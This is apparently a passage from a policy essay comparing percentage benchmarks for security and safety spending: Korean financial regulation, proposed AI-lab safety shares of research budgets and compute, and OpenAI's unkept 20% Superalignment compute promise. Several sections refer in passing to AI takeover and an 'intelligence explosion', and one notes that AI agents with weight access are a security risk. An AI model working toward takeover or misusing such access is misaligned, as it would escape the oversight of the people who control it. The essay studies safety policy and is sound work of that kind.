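Their own figures give this only limited support. In 2013, 49 securities firms averaged four security employees out of 826, and 41 insurers averaged seven out of 1,568. The rule implied a minimum of 0.25% of all employees (5% of 5%), or about two people at the average securities firm and four at the average insurer. The average firm therefore had roughly twice the minimum, although some firms may have employed only the minimum.

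A stronger objection is that a percentage leaves small firms with very small security teams. Park and Kim identify 19 separate security tasks at a financial firm, including vulnerability testing, access rights, staff training and emergency response. A team of four can't specialise in all 19, and most of them exist however few people the firm employs.

The number of employees may also be a poor guide to the amount of security work. Park and Kim asked 11 security managers at one Korean financial group to compare six measures of a company's size. The managers gave the number of information systems 32% of the total weight and the number of customer records 28%. The total number of employees came last with 7%. The panel was small, but its ranking makes sense because hackers attack servers and databases.

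A January 2014 breach shows another weakness of staffing ratios. Outsourced workers leaked customer data from three Korean card businesses. Park and Kim attribute the leak to a shortage of security staff and expertise, but the eight card companies in their table averaged 18 security employees out of 1,917 in 2013, almost four times the minimum. More security staff would have helped only if some of them had restricted what contractors could copy.

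The rule worked worst for cooperatives, which leave their IT and security to a central federation. The five federations had to meet the shares only for their own employees, although they also protected member cooperatives with about 112,000 more. Lim and Kim calculate that applying the shares to these extra employees would have required 281 security staff, but the federations assigned 37 to them. The true gap is smaller, because two federations share security staff with their affiliated banks and are counted as having none. The same question would arise for an AI laboratory that rents computers from a cloud company, since the cloud company's security staff protect the laboratory's model weights but appear in the cloud company's accounts.

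The Korean shares would set very different minimums for the hypothetical laboratory with 4,000 staff, depending on what counted as IT. The laboratory has 240 security staff. It would need ten if only 200 employees counted as IT staff, or 150 if 3,000 did, which seems fairer at a company that writes software. The budget share would require it to spend $28 million on security if IT meant office IT, or $1.08 billion if IT included compute. The laboratory spends $200 million, which is about seven times the first amount and less than a fifth of the second.

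### From fixed shares to general duties

Korean regulators have since moved away from detailed rules. In December 2022 they planned to let financial firms design their own security and to hold them responsible afterwards, The Asia Business Daily reported. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Proposes Revision to Supervisory Regulation on Electronic Financial Services* (2024) proposed cutting the rules from 293 to 166. The commission, which makes the rules that the watchdog enforces, argued that detailed rules had encouraged passive responses and hoped that firms would invest more once they could decide the details themselves. The revised regulation took effect in February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Preventing Data Center Outages... Mandatory Disaster Recovery Center Installation for Card Companies*.

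According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the first paragraph of the article that had contained the three shares requires financial firms to appoint a CISO and carry out a yearly security training plan. The commission also wants to introduce fines and make chief executives and boards more accountable, but Chambers notes that this second stage requires a change in the law.

### What Korean companies must disclose

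Outside finance, Korea has required disclosure instead of a minimum. Since 2022, companies that meet certain criteria for sector, revenue or number of users have had to publish how much they spend on security and how many people work on it. Bizhankook's *To Avoid Another Lotte Card Incident* reports that this requirement applied to 666 companies in 2025. Financial firms were exempt, but some disclosed voluntarily.

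Korean companies spend a large amount on security in total, but a small share of their sales. According to Bizhankook's *2.4234 Trillion Won Spent, But... Domestic Companies' Information Security Investment Falls Short*, 773 companies together spent about $1.7 billion, more than 14% above the previous year. A narrower group of 585 companies that had disclosed for three years running spent 0.13% of sales on security, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Companies Neglect Information Security Investment in the AI Era*. That is less than a fifth of the 0.69% of revenue in the IANS survey. However, the Korean figure is total security spending divided by total sales, so it mostly reflects the largest companies, which tend to spend a low share of revenue on security.

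Several of the disclosing companies develop AI models, including the internet companies Naver and Kakao and the three mobile carriers. Bizhankook's *Analysis of 8 ICT Firms' Disclosures* reports that all five spent less than 1% of revenue on security. Edaily reports that security made up 6.3% of one carrier's IT investment of about 2 trillion won for 2025. At another carrier, LG Uplus, security staff made up 7% of the IT workforce. These figures cover whole companies, including telephone networks, shops and customer databases, so they don't show how much Naver, for example, spends on protecting its models. The 6.3% figure would also be a poor benchmark for an AI laboratory because it reflects a telephone company's spending.

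The disclosures are still more useful than a survey average, because they name each company and give amounts as well as shares. A regulator who looked only at shares could favour a company that had barely increased its security spending over one that had nearly doubled it. Bizhankook's article on Lotte Card gives figures for two such companies, both cryptocurrency exchanges. Dunamu, which runs the exchange Upbit, spent only 6% more on security in 2023 than in 2022, but security's share of its IT investment rose from 6.4% to 9.4% because the company cut IT investment by 28%. Its rival Bithumb nearly doubled its security spending between 2020 and 2024 and tripled its security staff, but security's share of its IT investment fell from 18.3% to 9.9%.

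Woori Bank spent 44.4 billion won on security in 2024 and Kookmin Bank spent 42.5 billion, but security made up 12.3% of IT investment at Woori and 7.5% at Kookmin, which has a much larger IT budget. Hana Financial Group reported 26% in its own sustainability report, which is so much higher that it may well use a different definition.

Disclosure also depends on companies calculating their figures correctly. Samil PwC (2026), an accounting firm that sells help with these disclosures, reports that companies had to correct 52.5% of the disclosures in a sample that officials checked. The firm has an interest in making the task look difficult, but a correction rate anywhere near that level would make small differences between companies meaningless. Samil PwC also describes amendments that will extend the duty to all listed companies from 2027 and end the exemption for financial firms.

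### After the breaches of 2025

In 2025 hackers struck SK Telecom, Lotte Card, the online retailer Coupang and Upbit, among others. Jun reports that Lee Chan-jin, the head of Korea's financial watchdog, responded by calling Korean security spending "extremely low". Korean companies as a whole spent 6.4% of their IT budgets on security. Those in finance and insurance spent 9.6%, compared with 13% at leading financial institutions worldwide and more than 20% at some European banks.

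This compares the average Korean firm with leading firms elsewhere, so it would show a shortfall even if Korean firms matched the average elsewhere. Lee still had good reason to ask whether companies understood that a breach could bankrupt them. Jun reports that the authorities were planning legal reforms to make companies invest in security.

The Lotte Card breach complicates the argument for bringing back a minimum share. Security's share of the company's IT budget fell from 14.2% in 2020 to 9% in 2025, according to a lawmaker's office cited by Bizhankook. Critics blamed the private equity firm MBK Partners, which had bought the company. MBK replied that the figure covered only IT infrastructure and left out spending on staff. Even if the 9% is correct, it is above the old 7% minimum, which would not have required Lotte Card to spend more before the breach.

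Calls for a minimum nevertheless returned. The Asia Business Daily's *Card Companies' Hacking Responses Surge 1,554%* (2025) reports a lawmaker's survey of eight card companies, whose combined security budgets had grown by 22.6% since 2021. Over the same period, the number of hacking attempts that defenders responded to each day rose from about 6,900 to 114,000. The lawmaker concluded that budgets had lagged behind. But software can produce and block thousands of such attempts at almost no cost, so budgets need not grow in proportion to them.

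The Bank of Korea's statistics had tracked the sector's spending for years, but security's share of the bank's own IT budget fell from 14.7% in 2021 to 5.8% in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nearly 3,000 Hacking Attempts on Bank of Korea in 5 Years* (2025). The bank had seven security employees, one more than in 2018. It scored poorly in an assessment by the National Intelligence Service, and many of its security devices were five to seven years old. In this case the low share was at least consistent with other signs of neglect. The age of the devices is better evidence than the share because it shows what the bank needs to replace.

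The South Korean government mostly chose inspections and penalties over spending shares. The law firm Shin & Kim's *해킹 예방·대응력 강화를 위한 범부처 정보보호 종합대책 수립* (2025) summarises an October 2025 plan to check about 1,600 important IT systems for weaknesses. Under the plan, companies with serious defects could also lose their security certificates. Two amended laws, described in the law firm Hwawoo's *기타정책동향*, took effect in September and October 2026. Companies must now give their CISO executive rank, and those above a certain size must set up a security committee. The maximum fine for the worst data breaches, such as those affecting ten million people or more, rose from 3% to 10% of total revenue.

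These fines are also a percentage of revenue, but a company pays them for a security failure rather than for spending too little. At a company that spends 0.13% of its sales on security, the average among the 585, the maximum fine equals about 77 years of security spending. The fines give such a company a strong reason to prevent a breach and leave it free to choose how. The threat is less effective for a company that expects never to be caught, or one that a single breach would ruin anyway.

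Companies had already begun to spend more before the new fines applied. *Security Is Competitive Advantage* (Yun, 2026) reports that the three mobile carriers increased security investment by 22% to 367.5 billion won. *Coupang Invested 130 Billion Won in Information Security Last Year* (Kim, 2026) reports that Coupang raised its spending in 2025 by 52% to about 130 billion won and its security staff by 75% to 370. No minimum share required these increases. The companies may have anticipated the fines, but they had also just seen what a breach costs, as the banks had in 2011.

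## Shares proposed for safety and security at AI laboratories

When Korean regulators set their minimum shares, they could copy the average at foreign banks. No such average exists for AI laboratories, so people proposing shares for them have had to base their figures on something else. Most of these figures are for safety, but Anthropic has published one for security.

### A third of AI research budgets

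The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper asks major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on AI safety and ethical use, and describes this as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

The two descriptions are only loosely consistent. If a company spends $4 billion of a $12 billion AI research budget on safety, capabilities would get the same amount only if another $4 billion went to work in neither category. Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule for classifying research, there would be little such work, so strict parity would require spending about half of the budget on safety, not a third.

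Under Bengio and colleagues' proposal, the one-third share would pay for research on supervising models that are better than people at finding loopholes, understanding how models work inside, testing for dangerous capabilities, defending against AI-enabled attacks, reducing bias, and making models behave predictably in new situations. Their list does not mention protecting a laboratory's own model weights. They want governments to be ready to require protection against state-level hackers, but a company would apparently have to pay for that out of other money.

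The paper that proposes a one-third share gives several reasons for a large share: only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, bigger models will not solve the open problems by themselves, and being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. These reasons support spending more, but none of them explains why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The paper contains no calculation of the figure, and the sentence that proposes it cites only an earlier overview, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021).

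In October 2023, at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, scientists from China and the West asked leading AI developers for a "minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D on AI safety". The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces their statement. Winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, convened the meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

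The statement leaves out "ethical use", so a company could count work on bias toward the third only if it classed that work as safety. It also asks companies to commit to this spending, which goes further than recommending it. It calls on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". Presumably this means a third of what they spend on AI research, but the statement doesn't specify.

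Neither text sets a deadline or names anyone to check the spending. The dialogue's later work seems to have moved towards verification. The policy database AGORA summarises IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) as a call for safety institutes, emergency preparedness and independent audits, and mentions no spending share.

### Anthropic's 5–10% of employees

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". The policy sets out the safeguards the company will put in place as its models become more dangerous. It requires ASL-3 protections once a model could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.

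The standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against theft of its model weights by most attackers, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and its own staff. The staffing range appears in a list of things the company expects to need, along with access controls, monitoring and checks on suppliers. Anthropic also has to plan audits to show that it meets the standard, and it expects these to include independent tests by expert hackers. A company could pass with 4% of its staff in security, which would show that the estimate was too high, or fail with 10% if a criminal gang could still steal its weights.

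This is a better use of a percentage than the Korean staffing rule, because a company can't meet the standard just by hiring. The range still helps with planning, since a company with 1% of its staff in security can see that it probably needs to recruit.

But the policy does not explain where the range comes from or what "security-adjacent" work is. The hypothetical laboratory with 4,000 employees would need 200 to 400 people, so its 240 security staff would meet the lower end. If it also counted the 60 engineers who maintain its login systems, it would have 300. If it hired another 4,000 people to sell its products, the range would double to 400–800, although the weights would be no harder to guard.

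The range also doesn't cover protection against the most capable attackers. ASL-3 excludes governments that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by recruiting an insider. Anthropic planned a higher standard, ASL-4, against theft by states, but had not yet specified what it would involve. A laboratory that worries about foreign intelligence services therefore can't use 5–10% as a benchmark, except perhaps as a lower bound.

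Headcount may also become a worse denominator as AI takes over more of the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026. An AI agent with access to the weights is a security risk, but it does not count as an employee. If a laboratory replaced half of its researchers with agents, security's share of its staff would rise even if it had hired nobody to watch the agents.

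### Shares of compute

Most of the 2026 proposals set shares of compute, and several aim to slow AI development as well as support safety work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the US government require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research. This is the AI Futures Project proposal that Gan discusses.

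These two floors, 70% and 25%, would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. Even that 5% depends on how regulators define the total. In Dean and Larsen's invented example of a disclosure, 7% of a company's compute is idle. If the total included idle chips, the company would have to put some of them to work to meet both floors, because 70%, 25% and 7% add up to 102%.

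"Transparent" means companies would have to publish all code and results from the safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to decide whether each project was safety or capabilities work. A company could still use the 25% to improve its models, but its competitors would get the improvements too. The government would measure the models' capabilities and adjust both minimums accordingly.

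Lifland and colleagues call their ideas tentative and say they worked on them for most of a week. They offer 70% and 25% as examples and do not calculate them from any estimate of harm. Their simplest option, a temporary pause, shows that a safety share is a poor measure of danger. One way to enforce the pause would be to require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Safety research would then get 0%, even though the pause is the plan's most drastic restriction on new capabilities.

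In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed limiting capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare stricter measures.

In a milder illustrative version, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. The 66% includes customer conversations that the company later uses for training. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to classifiers that detect misuse and 7 to non-capabilities research. A company that gave all 46 points to serving customers would still comply with the cap.

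Forum user ptd (2026) makes a smaller request in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Laboratories would commit now to giving safety 25% of their compute by the time models score 205, and more as models improve further. Of these proposals, only this one includes a reason for its safety share. According to ptd, safety often accounts for 20–30% of the capital costs of nuclear plants, and 25% is the midpoint.

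The score of 205 comes from a separate comparison with the Chernobyl disaster, which caused about $700 billion of damage. ptd estimates that the worst AI attack so far caused roughly $3–6 billion of damage, when the strongest public model scored 169. If the danger doubles with every five points, as ptd assumes, the 36 points from 169 to 205 make AI about 147 times as dangerous. An attack could then cause $440–880 billion of damage, about as much as Chernobyl.

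ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified and inaccurate. Even if it were correct, it would only help to decide when safety should get 25%, not whether 25% is enough. The nuclear comparison is also weak as a basis for the share. The 20–30% is presumably what it costs to build a reactor that meets safety requirements, so engineers knew what they had to build before anyone could calculate a percentage. AI researchers don't yet know which measures would make a very capable model safe, and Bengio and colleagues say openly that technical work may not solve the problems in time.

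The table below applies each figure to the hypothetical laboratory. It assumes $10 billion of the laboratory's $15 billion in compute spending goes to research, and ignores salaries.

| Proposal | Share | Denominator | Reason for the number | At the hypothetical laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third for safety and ethical use | AI research budget | No calculation | At least $3.3 billion |
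| International Dialogue on AI Safety | At least a third for safety | AI research | No calculation | At least $3.3 billion |
| Anthropic | 5–10% for security | Employees | Company's own expectation | 200–400 people |
| Lifland and colleagues | At least 25% for safety and 70% for customers | Compute | Offered as examples | At least $3.75 billion for safety, at most $0.75 billion for capabilities |
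| Dean and Larsen | At most 15% for capabilities | Compute | Estimated delay of one year | At most $2.25 billion for capabilities |
| ptd | 25% for safety | Compute | Capital costs of nuclear plants | $3.75 billion for safety, up to $11.25 billion for capabilities |

ptd's proposal and the one by Lifland and colleagues would both give safety $3.75 billion, but capabilities could receive fifteen times as much under ptd's as under the other. Someone who mainly wants more safety research might accept either, but ptd's does very little for someone who thinks capabilities are advancing too fast. ptd knows this and hopes that a modest promise would set a precedent for a more sophisticated pause.

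### Letters, bills and essays without a number

The most prominent appeals of 2026 seem to have avoided percentages. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but they don't propose a spending share. thezvi points out that people could sign without agreeing on how large the risks are or when to act. Some of them would surely not have signed if the letter had also demanded a third of research budgets for safety and security.

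Laboratory leaders have mostly asked for tests and conditions. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and, if necessary, hold back their models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wants mandatory testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and a block on models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A company would have to show these improvements regardless of how much it had spent on them.

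The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *AI #179 Part 2* by thezvi, who had not yet studied the full bill. In that outline, spending matters only for deciding who needs a licence, since the full licensing scheme applies to companies with very large revenues and AI expenditure. Fist, Khan and colleagues come closer to a spending rule in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, proposing incentives for companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work once AI research becomes automated enough to pose severe risks. In outlining this idea, they do not specify how much should move, and they are not certain that such pacing would do more good than harm.

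One of their criteria is that a policy should not put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. A voluntary share could easily do that. If one laboratory gives a third of its research budget to safety and its rivals give 5%, the rivals will probably build better products and attract more investment. Anthropic expects its compute figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing, which suggests that competition influences those figures now.

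The laboratories could agree on a common share, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US antitrust law may treat joint commitments to slow development as agreements between competitors to restrict output or innovation. A joint minimum for safety might look less anticompetitive than a joint cap on capabilities, but at a company with fixed compute, a high enough minimum has much the same effect. A minimum set by law would avoid this antitrust risk, at least among companies under the same government.

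### Whether a large share is justified

The case for a large share is strongest where a company would not pay for its own accidents. Bengio and colleagues fear that companies will reap the rewards of AI and leave society to deal with the consequences. Suppose an accident would cause $500 billion of damage, but the company responsible could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt. A project that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $5 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company. If the project costs $3 billion, the company will not pay for it, although society would gain. Making the company liable doesn't solve this, because it can't pay more than it has.

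Companies probably spend too little on safety when left to themselves. But the example supports funding particular projects, and all the worthwhile ones together could cost more or less than a third of the budget. None of the proposals derives its safety share from an estimate of expected harm, and ptd compares damages only to set the date.

Supporters of a large share can reasonably reply that, as far as outsiders can tell, laboratories don't derive their present shares from expected harm either. It would be odd to keep the 6% of research compute from Anthropic's sample week merely because it already exists. If spending too little is much worse than spending too much, a rough guess that errs on the high side may be better than waiting for a good estimate. This argument supports a substantial increase from 6%, but it doesn't establish whether the share should be 15%, 33% or 50%.

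It is also unclear whether safety researchers could use so much money well. Raising safety's share of a fixed research budget from 6% to a third would multiply safety spending by more than five and cut everything else by about 29%. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and a laboratory that had to spend the money within a year would probably bid up their salaries and fund weak projects. But some safety work can use a great deal of compute without many new people. OpenAI, for example, could quickly spend a larger budget by extending its monitoring system to more models.

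Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments for public funders. In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. Such schemes are a sensible way to offer money to a small field because the funder pays only for results. But if nobody produces results, the funder keeps the money and falls short of the one-third share. A funder that took the share literally would then have to spend the money on something worse.

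Another argument for a spending share is that outsiders can easily monitor a single number, though Dean and Larsen show that producing and checking it would take considerable work. Companies would log and classify every computing job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. An outside auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen say that the basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

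If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 4% for non-capabilities research in their own example. An auditor could distinguish a company that gives safety 4% of its compute from one that gives 25%, but could not reliably tell 20% from 25%. Compute shares can therefore show large shifts in priorities, but are too imprecise for a rule that punishes a company for narrowly missing a minimum.

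Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly, for example to less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and regard compute shares as imperfect proxies. But they warn that risk assessments are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them more easily. Direct limits may be even harder to apply than compute shares, which an auditor can at least measure.

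The definition of safety is easier to stretch than any of the proposed numbers. Under the broad definition by Bengio and colleagues, a laboratory could easily relabel much of the work that makes its products reliable as safety. The publication rule proposed by Lifland and colleagues would discourage this, since competitors could copy whatever the laboratory published. However, some safety results, such as detailed tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, are too dangerous to publish, and companies could use any exception for such work to hide other research.

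Dean and Larsen argue that the exact definition of capabilities matters little as long as companies can't use "non-capabilities" compute to make large improvements to their models. This standard is reasonable for their cap, because useless research does not speed up AI development. It would not be enough for a minimum safety share, because a company could meet the minimum with harmless experiments that produce no knowledge about safety.

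## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to one area of safety research. Three months later, the International Dialogue on AI Safety asked developers to devote a third of their AI research spending to safety. OpenAI's promise has a longer public record than any other spending promise by an AI laboratory, but nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI has kept it.

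### The announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans. The opening paragraph says that OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

Further down, OpenAI wrote that the 20% would go to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. The opening paragraph suggests that the new team would get the compute, while the later passage ties the compute to a research problem that other teams could also work on. OpenAI did not promise compute for safety in general in either passage. It described the team's work as an addition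 to its existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

Other versions of the promise soon omitted the words "secured to date", though The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* kept the limit, reporting 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post referred to the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. OpenAI wrote only "20% of our compute" on a safety page recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

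### How much compute 20% could mean

Suppose OpenAI could use 100 units of compute in the first year, and the amount tripled every year. It would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 over the four years. A fifth of that total would be 800 units.

But "secured to date" points to the 100 units of the first year. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips for alignment researchers for four years, the researchers would get 20 units a year, or 80 in total. If it owed them a total of only 20 units over the four years, they would get 0.5% of the company's compute over that period.

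Kahn (2024), in the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cites a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never set clear rules for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table applies these schedules to the invented example.

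| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

The word "secured" makes this worse, because companies order chips and data centre capacity long before they can use them. If OpenAI had signed contracts for 1,000 of the 4,000 units by July 2023, a fifth of what it had secured would be 200 units, or 5% of the total.

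OpenAI's research plan could justify giving most of the compute late. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. This plan needs far more compute at the end than at the beginning. A late schedule would also take a very small share of a fast-growing company's compute, since the 17 units in the last row are 0.6% of the fourth year's compute. However, there is no public sign that OpenAI adopted this schedule or any other.

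### The refused requests

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

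Kahn's sources agreed that the team received too little compute but disagreed about when the problem began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Another said that the team had lacked compute from the start. The sources also said that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. A team with a guaranteed share would have had little need for such a person, so the 20% promise seems to have had little effect on how OpenAI allocated its chips.

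Leike is the main named source. After resigning, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The complaint about compute would prove little on its own, because few AI research teams think they have enough chips. The unnamed sources make it much more serious, although some of them may have resented the closure of the team. They also had good reasons to stay anonymous. Some feared losing their jobs, and others feared losing their shares, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from former employees who criticised it.

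The team did have some compute. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and set out a different approach to safety. Kahn reads their statement as putting much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future models. A company can reasonably change its research priorities after a year, but OpenAI had promised this compute for four years.

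### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a letter dated 22 July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what the actual percentage was.

The senators had left out "secured to date". In the invented example, they were asking about 60 units in the second year, but OpenAI might have believed it owed 20, 5 or 1. The company could therefore answer yes while meaning a much smaller amount.

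In a letter to US lawmakers, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), promising at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". In the passage about the promise, Kwon did not say how much compute safety research had received so far.

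OpenAI is right about who was supposed to get the compute, since it wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But "safety efforts" covers far more than superintelligence alignment. Suppose that in the first year OpenAI used 2 of its 100 units on superintelligence alignment, 8 on training current models to refuse dangerous requests, 6 on detecting misuse and 4 on testing. It would have given 20% to safety efforts across the company, but only 2 of those 20 units to the problem it named in 2023. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the real figures were similar.

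### The reported share of 1–2%

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an article about Altman in The New Yorker. The passages on the promise appear in thezvi's post *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the journalists that it actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If the 1–2% is a count of chips, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power was even lower.

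Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI denies this but does not dispute the figure of 1–2%.

The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% is roughly consistent with Kahn's reporting, although the two use different denominators. Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the New Yorker's figure appears to be a share of the company's compute while the team existed. If OpenAI's compute had doubled after July 2023, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, still far below 20%.

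Some people probably spoke to both Kahn and The New Yorker, since the team had only about 25 members when it closed, so the two reports' sources cannot be counted as ten independent witnesses. OpenAI's documents show what it promised and how it later described the promise, but the evidence for the size of the shortfall comes only from unnamed sources.

Murati's reported reply is hard to reconcile with a plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, although a first-year share of 1–2% would be consistent with one. If she had expected the rest to arrive later, she could have told Leike so, and would have had no reason to call the commitment unrealistic.

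thezvi concludes that the Superalignment project "was always fake". That goes further than the evidence, since the team existed, hired people and published research. Leike did tell The New Yorker that the project was "a pretty effective retention tool", and the 2023 announcement doubled as a job advertisement. OpenAI therefore gained something from the promise straight away, while the cost depended on decisions that it could postpone.

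Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleged that the company had betrayed its charitable mission, went to trial in the spring of 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), former employee Rosie Campbell testified that OpenAI would find its mission difficult to achieve without the kind of work its disbanded safety teams had done. On cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether she understood that AI development required massive amounts of compute. Her testimony supports the view that OpenAI gave up important work, but it does not help establish how much compute the Superalignment team had.

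The trial was a poor place to settle such questions. According to the Associated Press's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026), the judge told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". *Could anything but profit steer AI* reports that the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits of his case.

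The 20% cost of OpenAI's monitoring system is unrelated to this promise. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this cost is not a share of the company's chips.

### What the promise lacked

OpenAI could have made a promise that outsiders could check, such as "In every quarter until June 2027, the Superalignment team will use at least 20% of the chip hours that OpenAI uses for research, and an outside auditor will publish the figure." This wording specifies the denominator, the schedule and the recipient. The promise would still need a definition of superintelligence alignment, or OpenAI could move the engineers who train ChatGPT into the team and count their compute.

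The 2023 promise had none of these things. It named a purpose but did not define which work would count, and it set a four-year period without saying how much was due each year. That period ends in July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI still has time to deliver. If its compute has grown roughly as in the invented example, it could keep the promise with less than 1% of a year's supply.

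The case is good evidence that an unaudited promise can fail to protect a team's budget, but weaker evidence against benchmarks set as a share of spending. The executives responsible for the promise also decided the quarterly budgets, and they could have refused the team's requests just as easily if OpenAI had promised 10,000 chips. A fixed number of chips would have been harder to dispute, though, because people could disagree about what total the 20% applied to.

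The percentage was also useful because it let journalists compare the team's compute with a public figure and let senators ask the company a specific question. Without it, Leike's complaint would have been an ordinary dispute over resources.

The case also doesn't show whether 20% was a sensible amount. The New Yorker put the value of the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion. For a team of 25, $1 billion is $40 million per person, or $10 million a year each over four years. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's executives refused requests even when the team was far below the promised amount, so any doubts they may have had that 25 people could use that much compute well don't explain the refusals.

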